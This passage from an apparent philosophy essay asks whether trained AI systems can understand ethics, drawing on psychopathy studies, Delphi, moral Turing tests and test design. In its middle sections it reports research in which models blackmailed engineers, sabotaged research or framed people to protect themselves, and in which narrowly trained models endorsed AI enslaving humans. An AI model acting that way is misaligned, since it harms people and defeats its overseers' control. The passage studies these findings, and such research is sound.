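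However, all the people in these examples have felt something. Véliz could say that this makes their understanding possible, and that a being with no feelings would have nothing to start from. Semler admits that her own claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt a little pain should help anyone understand the rest of morality.

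### What pain adds

A robot that had never felt anything would have to take other people's word for the most important part of why hurting someone is bad. Suppose it was wrong to step on someone's foot because it hurt. The pain is bad mainly because of how it feels. The robot could know that pain keeps people awake and that they avoid it and call it bad, but these are facts about what pain does and what people say about it. In this respect the robot would be like Eleanor, who believes that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend told her.

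Semler mentions Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Semler says, plausibly, that Mary already has the concept of red. But many philosophers think she learns what red looks like when she first sees it. If pain is bad because of what it feels like, a being that knows every physical fact about pain but has never felt it does not know the feeling that makes it bad.

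The second question is harder for Véliz to answer. In the trust-fund letter, the doctor may have been happy for all ten years of the marriage, but the husband still wronged the doctor, who was deciding how hard to work without knowing about the money. Understanding why this was wrong requires knowing what a decision is and why information matters to it, and it is not obvious that remembering pain would help. A defender of Véliz might say that informed decisions matter only because people care how their lives go, and that caring is a feeling. But caring how your life goes may just be wanting it to go a certain way, and Semler has argued that wanting need not involve feeling.

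A system without feelings would probably miss part of why cruelty is wrong, but it is much less clear that the system would miss anything about why deception or unfairness is wrong. It might still judge cruelty well. Similarly, doctors routinely ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10 and treat them accordingly, without feeling the pain themselves.

### The evidence from psychopathy

No human being lacks all feeling, but people with psychopathy show little guilt or sympathy, and both sides of the debate cite them. Véliz says they can report what others think is right and wrong without any moral conviction of their own. Semler thinks people with psychopathy may be bad moral agents who understand morality but are not moved by it.

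In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave ten psychopaths and ten other offenders the test that Smetana used with children, which asks whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it. The other offenders distinguished moral wrongs, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. The psychopaths did not, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining their answers. Surprisingly, they treated breaches of convention as moral wrongs. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed and, unable to tell the two kinds apart, condemned both.

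In a 2012 study of 109 offenders, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this incentive by telling the offenders how many of the acts were of each kind, so that condemning everything would not help. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict performance, but IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. Their study had a much larger sample and a better method than Blair's, so Blair's result is weak support for Véliz.

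Other studies suggest that psychopathy affects what people choose more than what they judge. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked people whether an act in a dilemma was acceptable and whether they would do it. They found that psychopathic traits affected only the second answer. However, a study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* suggests that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in what they think society's standards are. It asked some American online workers whether they found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different components of psychopathy predict opposite decisions in dilemmas, which may be why earlier studies disagreed.

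One finding does fit Véliz's view quite well. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathy was more closely associated with judgements about frightening people than with judgements about physically hurting them. The association was partly explained by how people said a frightening remark would make them feel. So someone who is rarely afraid may find it harder to see what is wrong with scaring others. The statistical evidence for this explanation was thin, however (p = 0.044).

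These studies of psychopaths test whether weak guilt and sympathy damage moral understanding, and the damage seems to be smaller than researchers once thought. Because psychopaths still feel pain, pleasure and anger, the studies can't show what would happen without any feeling at all. Véliz notes that psychopaths who tolerate more pain also tend to be more callous, and suspects that morality requires some minimum of sensitivity. That might be true of people, who learn about harm partly from their own pain, but not of a system that learned about it another way.

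### Whether a competent machine would refute sentimentalism

Sentimentalism is the view that morality depends on feelings. Lazar asks whether a morally competent AI system without sentience would be a counterexample to it. The answer depends on the kind of sentimentalism.

Some sentimentalists think that acts are wrong because of how people feel about them, or would feel if they knew the facts. This view is compatible with a machine that judges acts competently without feeling anything. Similarly, a person with no sense of humour could learn to predict which jokes an audience will find funny, even though the audience's laughter is what makes them funny.

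Others, called sentimentalists, think that judging an act wrong means having a feeling about it, such as disapproval. They could say that a machine without feelings makes no moral judgements, however good its answers, and only reports what people would judge. But this claim becomes less convincing as the machine improves. Suppose it condemned a practice that nearly everybody around it accepted, gave a reason nobody had thought of, and convinced people. It could hardly be reporting their judgement, because they had not yet made it. A sentimentalist could say that it had worked out what they would feel after hearing the reason. That is possible, but the machine would still have found the reason before anyone felt anything about it.

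A third, psychological version is that a mind needs emotions to learn morality. A non-sentient system that had learned morality would refute this as a claim about all minds, though the claim might still be true of humans. One could also argue that the system had learned from text written by people who had emotions, so somebody's feelings were necessary even if the system's own were not.

Lazar also asks whether sentimentalism would gain support if an AI system's moral judgements depended on circuits that work like emotions. This finding would support sentimentalists who think emotions matter because of what they do, such as directing attention to a victim. It would support Véliz, who thinks the feeling itself is necessary, only if there were some reason to believe that the circuits produced feeling.

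### Whether any of this is about optimisation

None of these arguments depends on a machine being trained with a loss or a reward. If Véliz is right, a hand-written program that feels nothing is in the same position as a trained network. Sparrow says that machines cannot be ethical "no matter how they are programmed, or have learned to behave". Of these arguments, only the first one from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser depends on how engineers build a machine, and it targets hand-written instructions rather than training.

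Philosophical Disquisitions mentions the possibility of copying a human brain in detail on a computer. Nobody would have optimised the copy, but it would still fail Véliz's condition if it felt nothing, while an optimised system that felt pain and pleasure would meet it. She accepts that AI systems may one day have values of their own, and says that sentience, which might require a body, would make this possible. Sparrow finds it hard to imagine a machine that could feel remorse, and suspects that if one could, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

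These arguments establish the structural claim only if optimisation cannot produce sentience, and neither Véliz nor Sparrow argues for that. They are a stronger objection to the implementation claim. If understanding requires feeling, better examples and reward models will not be enough unless the resulting system also feels something, and there is no agreed way to build such a system or check whether one exists.

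## Whether training on human text and approval can yield more than imitation

Suppose a system could understand ethics without feeling anything. It would still have to learn ethics from training that rewards it for predicting what people write and for giving answers they approve of. Some critics conclude that the result can only be an imitation of people's moral opinions. Their reasoning can be called the proxy argument, because approval stands in for rightness:

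1. Training rewards a system for matching what people write or approve of.
2. What people write or approve of sometimes differs from what is right.
3. A system learns what its training rewards.
4. So it learns what people write or approve of, and not what is right.

Suppose a model has to predict what people in Huckleberry Finn's town say about helping Jim escape, and 80% of them call it wrong. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.8 and "right" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50, the lowest possible, while one that gives "right" a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 3.69. If a model had arrived at the correct verdict, gradient descent would push it back towards the town's opinion.

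### Delphi

The best-known system trained on people's moral verdicts is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Users typed in a short description of an act, and Delphi replied with a judgement such as "it's rude". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built it by training a language model with 11 billion parameters on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). The judgements came mainly from educated white Americans doing paid work online, according to their later journal version (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, 2025).

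On examples it had not seen, Delphi's answers matched these workers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. Its answers also changed with context. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with details of this kind, and whenever a detail changed people's judgement, Delphi's answer changed in the same direction.

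Delphi's failures were just as striking. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 and even $15 million as okay, and only $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Delphi also labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

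In a more systematic test, Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi about 8,000 statements that applied human rights to 213 groups, such as "poor people have the right to own property". It rejected 1.3% of them, most often when they concerned poor or homeless people. When the statements said instead that people *should* have these rights, it rejected only 0.2%. So Delphi had partly learned the difference between how the world is and how people think it ought to be.

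These accuracy figures measure agreement with the workers, so they do not count against the proxy argument, and GPT-4's lower score does not mean that it was worse at ethics.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that a system like Delphi can at best mimic the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. An earlier version of their critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), compares this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the true weight, but an ox has a single weight that anyone can check, and the paper calls it a category error to treat morality the same way. Averaging also works only if people's mistakes cancel out. In a society that accepts slavery, most people make the same mistake, so the average keeps it. Talat and colleagues give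 prejudice against Roma in parts of Europe as a present-day example.

They also reject Jiang and colleagues' claim that Delphi only describes people's morality. Someone who asks whether to do something and reads "it's wrong" has received a prescription they cannot argue with. This is a good objection to using Delphi as an oracle. It applies less clearly to later language models, because their training text also contains arguments, such as Frederick Douglass's speeches against slavery, and a poll taken in 1850 would have contained very little of that reasoning.

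### What good prediction requires

A system learns to give the answers its training rewards, but it also has to learn some way of producing them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, consider a model that has to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. It is unlikely to have seen this calculation before, so the reliable way to predict the next line is to do the multiplication. Predicting people's behaviour can make similar demands. They gave a story to a version of Claude that had only been through pre-training. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model continued it by having David write her a lukewarm reference. It could hardly have done so without some representation of what David wanted and what Linda didn't know.

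Moral verdicts may be like this too. If a columnist condemns a secret because of the choices it took away from someone, a model that represents those choices will predict the column better than one that has only learned that columnists dislike secrets. A model may even need the truth to predict mistakes. If it had to predict thousands of pupils' wrong answers in division, it would do well to work out the correct result first and then apply the pupils' usual mistake, although Kilov and colleagues rightly note that predicting such errors does not amount to being good at mathematics. Likewise, a model that correctly predicts the verdict of Huck's town might represent both Jim's suffering and the townspeople's indifference to it. Later training could then draw on the representation of Jim's suffering and leave out the indifference.

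This shows only that prediction can lead a model to represent moral reasons. The model may also find shortcuts, as Delphi presumably did with Christmas presents. Training a model to predict judgements rewards it for representing the considerations that influence people, including bad ones, but not for finding a consideration that nobody has noticed. So the reply makes it plausible that a model could reach the level of understanding in its training text, which at its best is high, but going further would take something other than predicting judgements.

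### Natural selection and human morality

People are also products of processes that did not reward ethical understanding. Natural selection favoured whatever left more surviving offspring, and children learn partly from food, pain and their parents' praise. If people understand ethics anyway, a process can reward one thing and produce an understanding of another. The proxy argument then fails as a general argument, because it would also prove that people do not understand ethics.

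This existence argument shows that such learning is possible, but not that it is likely in a language model. Natural selection produced brains that could learn many things, and Railton thinks people then learn morality over a lifetime among other people. Unlike natural selection, preference training grades individual answers, so it penalises a model that is right when the raters are wrong. Human communities also punish people who are right, but that doesn't always make them give up their views. Abolitionists in the United States kept printing after mobs wrecked their presses.

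The philosopher Sharon Street draws a very different lesson from evolution. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues against realists, who think that some things are good or right whatever attitudes anyone has. People tend to value their children's survival and to think that they should return favours, and creatures with these attitudes left more descendants. So selection has had a great influence on what people value. Street argues that if this influence had nothing to do with moral truth, people's values could be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. If it did, realists have to say that our ancestors had more children because they perceived moral truths. Street finds this a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one, that people who care for their children have more children who survive.

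If Street is right, a realist can't simply assume that people understand ethics, as the existence argument does. But this wouldn't show that machines in particular cannot understand it, since people would be in the same position. Street herself concludes that realism is false and that moral truths depend on what people value, which would make human attitudes more than a proxy for moral truth. Approval can still mislead, because what a rater approves of in thirty seconds may differ from what she would endorse after thinking it over.

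A realist could answer that people used a general ability to reason, which had evolved for other purposes, to criticise the attitudes selection gave them, just as they used it to prove theorems that never helped anybody survive. Street replies that people who criticise one of their values have to rely on other values, which selection has also shaped. A language model has the same problem, because it can compare a moral verdict only with other things it learned from people. This circularity can be avoided in mathematics.

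### Mathematics and the missing checker

Language models first learn mathematics from text that contains many mistakes. Yet by late 2026 AI systems had proved major theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Imitation alone would not explain this, since there was no human proof to imitate. Developers can train these systems on problems for which a program verifies the answer or checks every step of a formal proof, so an argument that only looks convincing gets no reward. The system can try a huge number of approaches and keep what works, including methods that nobody has written down.

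Nobody has a program like this for ethics. For *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) collected 185 dilemmas from classic novels and had a model express each one in logic, as a situation and two duties. A solver then checked whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both, and 156 dilemmas passed. The solver could establish that the duties conflicted, but not which one should take priority.

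So they rewarded good arguments instead. A small model from Google wrote eight arguments about each dilemma and compared them in pairs, and training reinforced the ones it preferred. (Its preferences agreed fairly well with human ratings of argument quality.) The model became more consistent. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases, and afterwards in only 6.6%. But its judgement did not improve on other tests:

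| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the side of whoever tells the story, from either perspective | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model also learned to sound like someone giving a verdict, writing "must" and "should" much more often. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes that something similar happens widely. It uses the term "moral ventriloquism" for models learning the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning from training without the development that normally leads to it. A larger model with a better judge might do better than the one De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used. But even a better judge of arguments would not establish that their conclusions are true, because people can argue well for false ones.

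Coherence is another candidate. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) took models that had only been pre-trained and, without using any human labels, searched for the moral labels that fitted together best. On Delphi's Norm Bank and another benchmark, these labels beat those from every pre-trained model and chatbot they compared. Training on them worked about as well as training on human labels, or better. Much of what Delphi's builders had paid people to write down was apparently already in ordinary text. However, they again measured success by agreement with human verdicts, and a consistent defender of slavery would also have coherent labels.

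The closest thing people have to a checker is probably the method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They adjust their principles to fit their judgements about cases, and their judgements to fit their principles, until the two agree. Jiang and colleagues tried a simple version of this by combining Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and having a program look for the most consistent overall answer. Talat and colleagues would add that people who disagree, especially those whom a decision affects, need to be able to object. This process corrected the acceptance of slavery, but it took centuries, so it is too slow to mark answers at the scale training requires.

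Ethics has no equivalent of a proof-checking program, for humans or for machines. Mathematicians managed without such programs for more than two thousand years, so the lack of a checker does not show that an optimised system cannot understand ethics. But it does mean that success in mathematics is weak evidence that similar success will follow in ethics. It also makes progress hard to recognise, because a new moral insight and a new moral mistake would both look like disagreement with the raters. Developers can still train a system on cases where people are confident of the answer, but much then depends on what the system carries over to other cases.

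### How narrow training spreads

In 2025 researchers discovered that training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can make it behave badly in unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe training GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. They then asked the model eight questions unrelated to security, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o never gave a harmful answer to these questions, but the retrained one did 20% of the time, and a retrained GPT-4.1 about half the time. The harmful answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman. Betley and colleagues call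 this effect emergent misalignment.

A model trained on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did a model trained on the same flawed code with requests that asked for it, for example to teach a class. The difference between the two flawed-code versions was moral, because the programmer betrayed someone's trust only in the original. One could conclude that the model trained on the original version had recognised betrayal and generalised from that.

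Another experiment makes this less convincing. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the lists, which often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. Writing a list of numbers does not betray or injure anybody, yet the trained model also gave harmful answers to the eight questions, especially when their format resembled that of the lists. It seems to have learned an association with evil rather than anything about why harming people is wrong.

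Marks and colleagues offer a general explanation, the persona selection model. During pre-training, a language model learns to simulate many characters, both real and fictional. Later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant, and each training example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so a model trained on such examples starts to play a malicious character everywhere. Flawed code provided for a class doesn't suggest malice, because the person providing it is just being helpful. The same idea explains an odder result, in which a model trained to use outdated names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, apparently because the training examples suggested that the assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

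There is some evidence for this inside the networks. One group of researchers found a pattern of activity that controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and also occurs when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their model explains, and other researchers prefer accounts that don't mention characters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats the effect as ordinary generalisation, which depends on how similarly the original model represents the training data and the test questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that misalignment spreads unevenly, and that a network's activity on a question before the narrow training helps to predict how badly it will answer afterwards. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained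 on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice make directly harmful recommendations. A single change from good to evil would not produce this difference.

If the persona selection model is roughly right, a language model is a little like a novelist. A novelist who can write both a saint and a swindler, in situations that no earlier book contains, must understand something about honesty. That understanding would be a form of analytical competence, while which character the model plays is a matter of practical competence. Training on 6,000 examples of bad code may change the model's practical competence without much effect on its analytical competence. However, novelists can also rely on stock characters, and an assistant that writes flawed code and then praises Nazis sounds more like a stock villain than a real dishonest programmer.

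Good behaviour learned from narrow training can also generalise. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 answers to harmful requests. In the narrow versions, the harmful requests were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. A larger model had rewritten the answers to fit one of four sets of principles: consequentialist, Kantian, Aristotelian, or one that made the AI subordinate to humans. All the narrowly trained models became safer in general, including on kinds of request excluded from the training data. They also tended to adopt the outlook behind their answers. For example, a model narrowly trained on consequentialist answers later agreed more with general consequentialist statements than with Kantian ones.

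Refusing to help with harassment is much the same act under any of these ethical theories, so the models must have learned something from the explanations in the answers. But agreeing with a statement of consequentialism is much easier than judging a new case as a thoughtful consequentialist would. Del Pinal and colleagues also found that some sets of principles carried over better than others.

### Training on reasons

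The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is based on the idea that reasons generalize better than rules. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, instead of listing separate principles as the previous version did, but it keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. When its aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining human oversight, even over its other ethical judgements. Anthropic's reason is that training may have left Claude with mistaken beliefs or flawed values. In mathematics, a checker would catch many such mistakes. Marks and colleagues also see the constitution as a way to give the model a new character to play, because so many fictional AIs are like the Terminator.

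In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether training a model on ethical reasons improves its behavior. They used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could protect itself or reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then produced new examples by instructing the assistant to care about things like honesty and established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant acted as well as before, but it now discussed its ethical reasons. Training on these examples reduced the rate to about 3%.

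In another set of examples, the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training on these reduced the rate as much as training on 28 times as much text about the AI's own dilemmas, and the resulting model also behaved better in a broader assessment. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

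These results are hard to explain if training can teach a model only to copy acts. Examples of the right act in situations much like the test had little effect, while explanations of what someone else should do changed what the model itself did. This is encouraging for Lazar's bet that better moral analysis will lead to better conduct. But the explanations may have worked by giving the model a more scrupulous character to play, without improving its grasp of why blackmail is wrong. The instructions behind the 3% result described such a character, one "deeply opposed to deception" that leaves final decisions to humans. To test this, researchers could train a model on equally long explanations from an equally scrupulous assistant whose reasons were irrelevant to the case. If those worked just as well, the content of the reasons would not explain the improvement.

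Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. With enough of this material, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Other kinds of later training may preserve a model's values less well. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that models previously trained in compassion for animals were worse at moral reasoning in English after general training in helpfulness than after training in programming.

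One of Anthropic's findings fits the idea of imitation rather well. Models trained on the constitution gave somewhat different answers when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked "what do you think?" The gap persisted in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Similarly, a student who has studied Kant carefully can say what he believed about lying and then give a different opinion of her own.

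## What a test of ethical understanding has to rule out

A useful test of ethical understanding needs questions that a system with understanding and one that only imitates it would probably answer differently. The best-known early proposal for testing machines in ethics did not require such questions, because it relied on what human judges thought of the answers.

### Moral Turing tests

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a moral version, in which the conversation is about right and wrong. A machine could fail this test by giving noticeably better answers than a person. They therefore also suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says whose answers are more moral and the machine passes if it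 does at least as well as the person.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues tried both versions on GPT-4 in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), except that the judges read finished answers and could not ask questions. Each answer explained why one of ten acts was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five broke conventions, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers collected explanations from 68 students in an introductory philosophy course and chose the best one for each act. For GPT-4, they used its first attempt at each. Then 286 American adults compared the explanations in pairs, without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

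The judges rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent, rational, fair and trustworthy than the students', and agreed with them more. They saw no clear difference in compassion. The preference was moderate. It was largest for intelligence, where the average judge, over ten pairs, chose GPT-4's explanation about three more times than the student's. Afterwards the researchers revealed that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked which one. The typical judge got seven out of ten right. So GPT-4 passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers were too good. Many judges said they had relied on length and word choice, and GPT-4's explanations were about a quarter longer.

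None of this shows that GPT-4 understood why robbery is wrong. The student in that pair wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man, while GPT-4 mentioned the victim's right to safety and autonomy. A model trained on thousands of similar explanations could write GPT-4's answer without understanding what a right is. Developers also train these models to produce answers that people prefer, so that preference shows mainly that the training worked.

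Judges also respond to things that have little to do with moral reasoning. In *A moral Turing test*, a later series of experiments from Google DeepMind, people were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was. Typos and the answer's length also affected how much they agreed.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The philosopher Ned Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that human judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

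An agreed definition of a sensible reply would remove the need for judges. But Block argues that a machine could reply sensibly to anything anyone typed and still have no intelligence. Because there are only so many sentences of a given length, only a finite number of sensible conversations fit into an hour, and programmers could in principle write them all down. Whenever someone typed something, the machine would find a stored conversation that matched the exchange so far and print the next line. The list could include every letter to an advice column, with a wise answer and replies to every follow-up question. The machine would then appear to have all six abilities that Hills associates with understanding, although it would only be searching a list.

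Good answers never strictly prove understanding, because a machine could in principle look up every answer in a stored list. But nobody could build such a machine. If the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each of 30 turns, the list would need $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Any imitator that fits inside a real computer has to use shortcuts that give wrong answers somewhere, and a tester's job is to find out where.

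Block does not think a machine has to work like a human brain to be intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but who process information quite differently from us. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they are not intelligent. Likewise, a language model may weigh a husband's deceit in a way that no human brain does and still respond to what was wrong with it.

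### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues, including Joshua May and researchers at Google DeepMind, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing moral competence. Its central concern is the facsimile problem, which is that a model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning without the competence such reasoning normally expresses. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) explains that a language model's design does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning in the answer.

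The problem is worse when models have already seen the questions. According to UAB Reporter's account of the roadmap, today's models have in effect memorised the tests that psychologists wrote for people, along with the commentary on the answers. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, when they slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's significantly less well, although the size of the drop varied between models. Part of the earlier match may therefore have come from the models having seen the original scenarios before.

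Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, which use new cases where a likely shortcut leads to the wrong answer. In one of their examples, a man is infertile and his father donates sperm for artificial insemination, so the man will raise a child who is biologically his half-sibling. A model that has learned to condemn anything resembling incest may condemn this too because of the family relationships.

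Moore and Gottlieb compare two versions of such a case in *Moral evaluations*, their notes for a Stanford class. In one, the father insists on sleeping with his son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. A model that responds only to the family relationships would treat these alike. A thoughtful person might have doubts about the clinic donation too, perhaps for the child's sake, so a tester should also look at the reasons the model gives. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes a similar test to catch models that have learned only the language of mature moral reasoning, using dilemmas in which the more impressive-sounding answer is wrong.

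A second difficulty in the roadmap is moral multidimensionality, meaning that many considerations bear on a case and affect one another. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but not if you are planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues suggest writing cases with many replaceable details, some morally relevant and others not, and changing them to see how the verdict changes, if at all. Such tests can help confirm that a model is competent as well as show when it isn't. In the trust-fund letter, for instance, a tester could let the doctor know about the money from the start, which should change the verdict, or move the monthly payment from the 1st to the 15th, which should not.

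Models also change their answers for reasons that would rarely sway a person. The roadmap mentions a case in which researchers asked identical questions in two formats, multiple choice and a short reply in the model's own words, and got substantially different and sometimes opposite answers. Testers therefore have to repeat each case in several formats, or they may credit a model with a moral view that it expresses only in multiple-choice questions.

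### How much a passed test is worth

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why familiar tests are worth so little. Let $U$ mean that a system understands ethics and $I$ that it is an imitator, and assume that it must be one or the other. If the system passes a test, then

$P(U \mid pass) = \dfrac{P(pass \mid U)\,P(U)}{P(pass \mid U)\,P(U) + P(pass \mid I)\,P(I)}$

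Suppose that before the test you think there is a 0.2 probability that the system understands. The test is a well-known benchmark, which a system with understanding would pass with probability 0.95. An imitator would pass with probability 0.85, since it has read plenty of similar questions. If the system passes, the probability that it understands is

$\dfrac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.85 \times 0.8} = \dfrac{0.19}{0.87} \approx 0.22$

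You have learned almost nothing. Now suppose the test uses new cases on which the usual shortcuts fail. A system with understanding might find these harder too, and pass with probability 0.9, but an imitator would pass with a probability of only 0.15. A pass then gives

$\dfrac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.8} = \dfrac{0.18}{0.30} = 0.6$

The numbers are invented, but the lesson does not depend on them. The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how much more likely a system with understanding is to pass than an imitator is. In this example, it is six times as likely to pass the new test but only about 1.1 times as likely to pass the benchmark. A benchmark can be difficult, and a model can score very high on it, without changing this ratio much.

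Passing ten familiar benchmarks would raise the probability only from 0.2 to about 0.43, even if the results were independent. They probably would not be, because a model trained on the answers to one benchmark has most likely been trained on the answers to others. A new test also becomes less useful over time. Once people publish its cases and discuss them online, later models will train on that discussion, and an imitator will be more likely to pass.

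The hardest number to estimate is the imitator's chance of passing, because it depends on which shortcuts the imitator might use. Block's machine would pass any test that a system with understanding would pass, so no test can provide evidence against it. People can dismiss it only because such a machine could not exist, which makes its prior probability practically zero. Testers need cases designed to expose shortcuts that a real model could have learned, such as reacting to the word "secret".

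The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who is certain that no optimised system can understand ethics starts at 0, and the formula then gives 0 whatever the system does. Only a fault in their argument could give them a reason to change their mind.

### What researchers have tested so far

An imitator has a good chance of passing most existing tests. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. Of these papers, 96% used static datasets, which are fixed lists of cases. One list had eight medical vignettes and another had more than 97,000 versions of the trolley problem. Later models may have been trained on any of these lists that were public.

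In 75% of the papers, the researchers compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the verdicts of online workers or experts. A model can do well on such a comparison by predicting what those people will say, as Delphi did. Only three papers, or 4%, tested whether a model recognises that it needs more information before it can judge. If someone writes "My husband lied to me about money. Should I leave him?", a sensible friend would want to know more, but in most of these experiments the model had no opportunity to ask.

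Snoswell and colleagues' strongest criticism is that almost every case researchers used was a short description in which nearly everything mentioned was morally relevant, like the cases Guarini gave his network in 2006. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. They also found that researchers asked models to justify their verdicts in about half the papers, but never investigated whether the verdicts actually depended on those justifications.

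The survey covers little of the research since mid-2025, and some newer tests are better designed. Kilov and colleagues, for example, hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. But many older results are still cited as evidence of what models understand, and most of them come from tests that a good imitator could pass.

### Tests for each of Hills's abilities

Hills's list of abilities is useful for designing better tests because each ability suggests a different way an imitator might go wrong. The table uses the trust-fund letter where possible.

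| Ability | A possible test | Rival explanation that a pass makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Following an explanation | Offer several explanations of a verdict, one with a faulty step, and ask where it goes wrong | The model agrees with anything that sounds moral |
| Explaining in its own words | Ask about an unfamiliar case, then question each step of the answer | The model repeats explanations from its training text |
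| Getting from the reason to the verdict | Describe the fund and the doctor's long hours without using words such as "lie" or "secret" | The model reacts to loaded words |
| Doing the same in a similar case | Pair the wife who hides her coming job loss with the man who hides a lottery win for a week to buy a present | The model has memorised a rule against secrets about money |
| Getting from the verdict to the reason | Say that the husband did wrong, and ask which of thirty facts about the couple explains why | The model predicts verdicts without connecting them to reasons |
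| Doing the same in a similar case | Use a secret that affects no decision but breaks a promise, and ask why it is wrong | The model gives the same stock reason for every secret |

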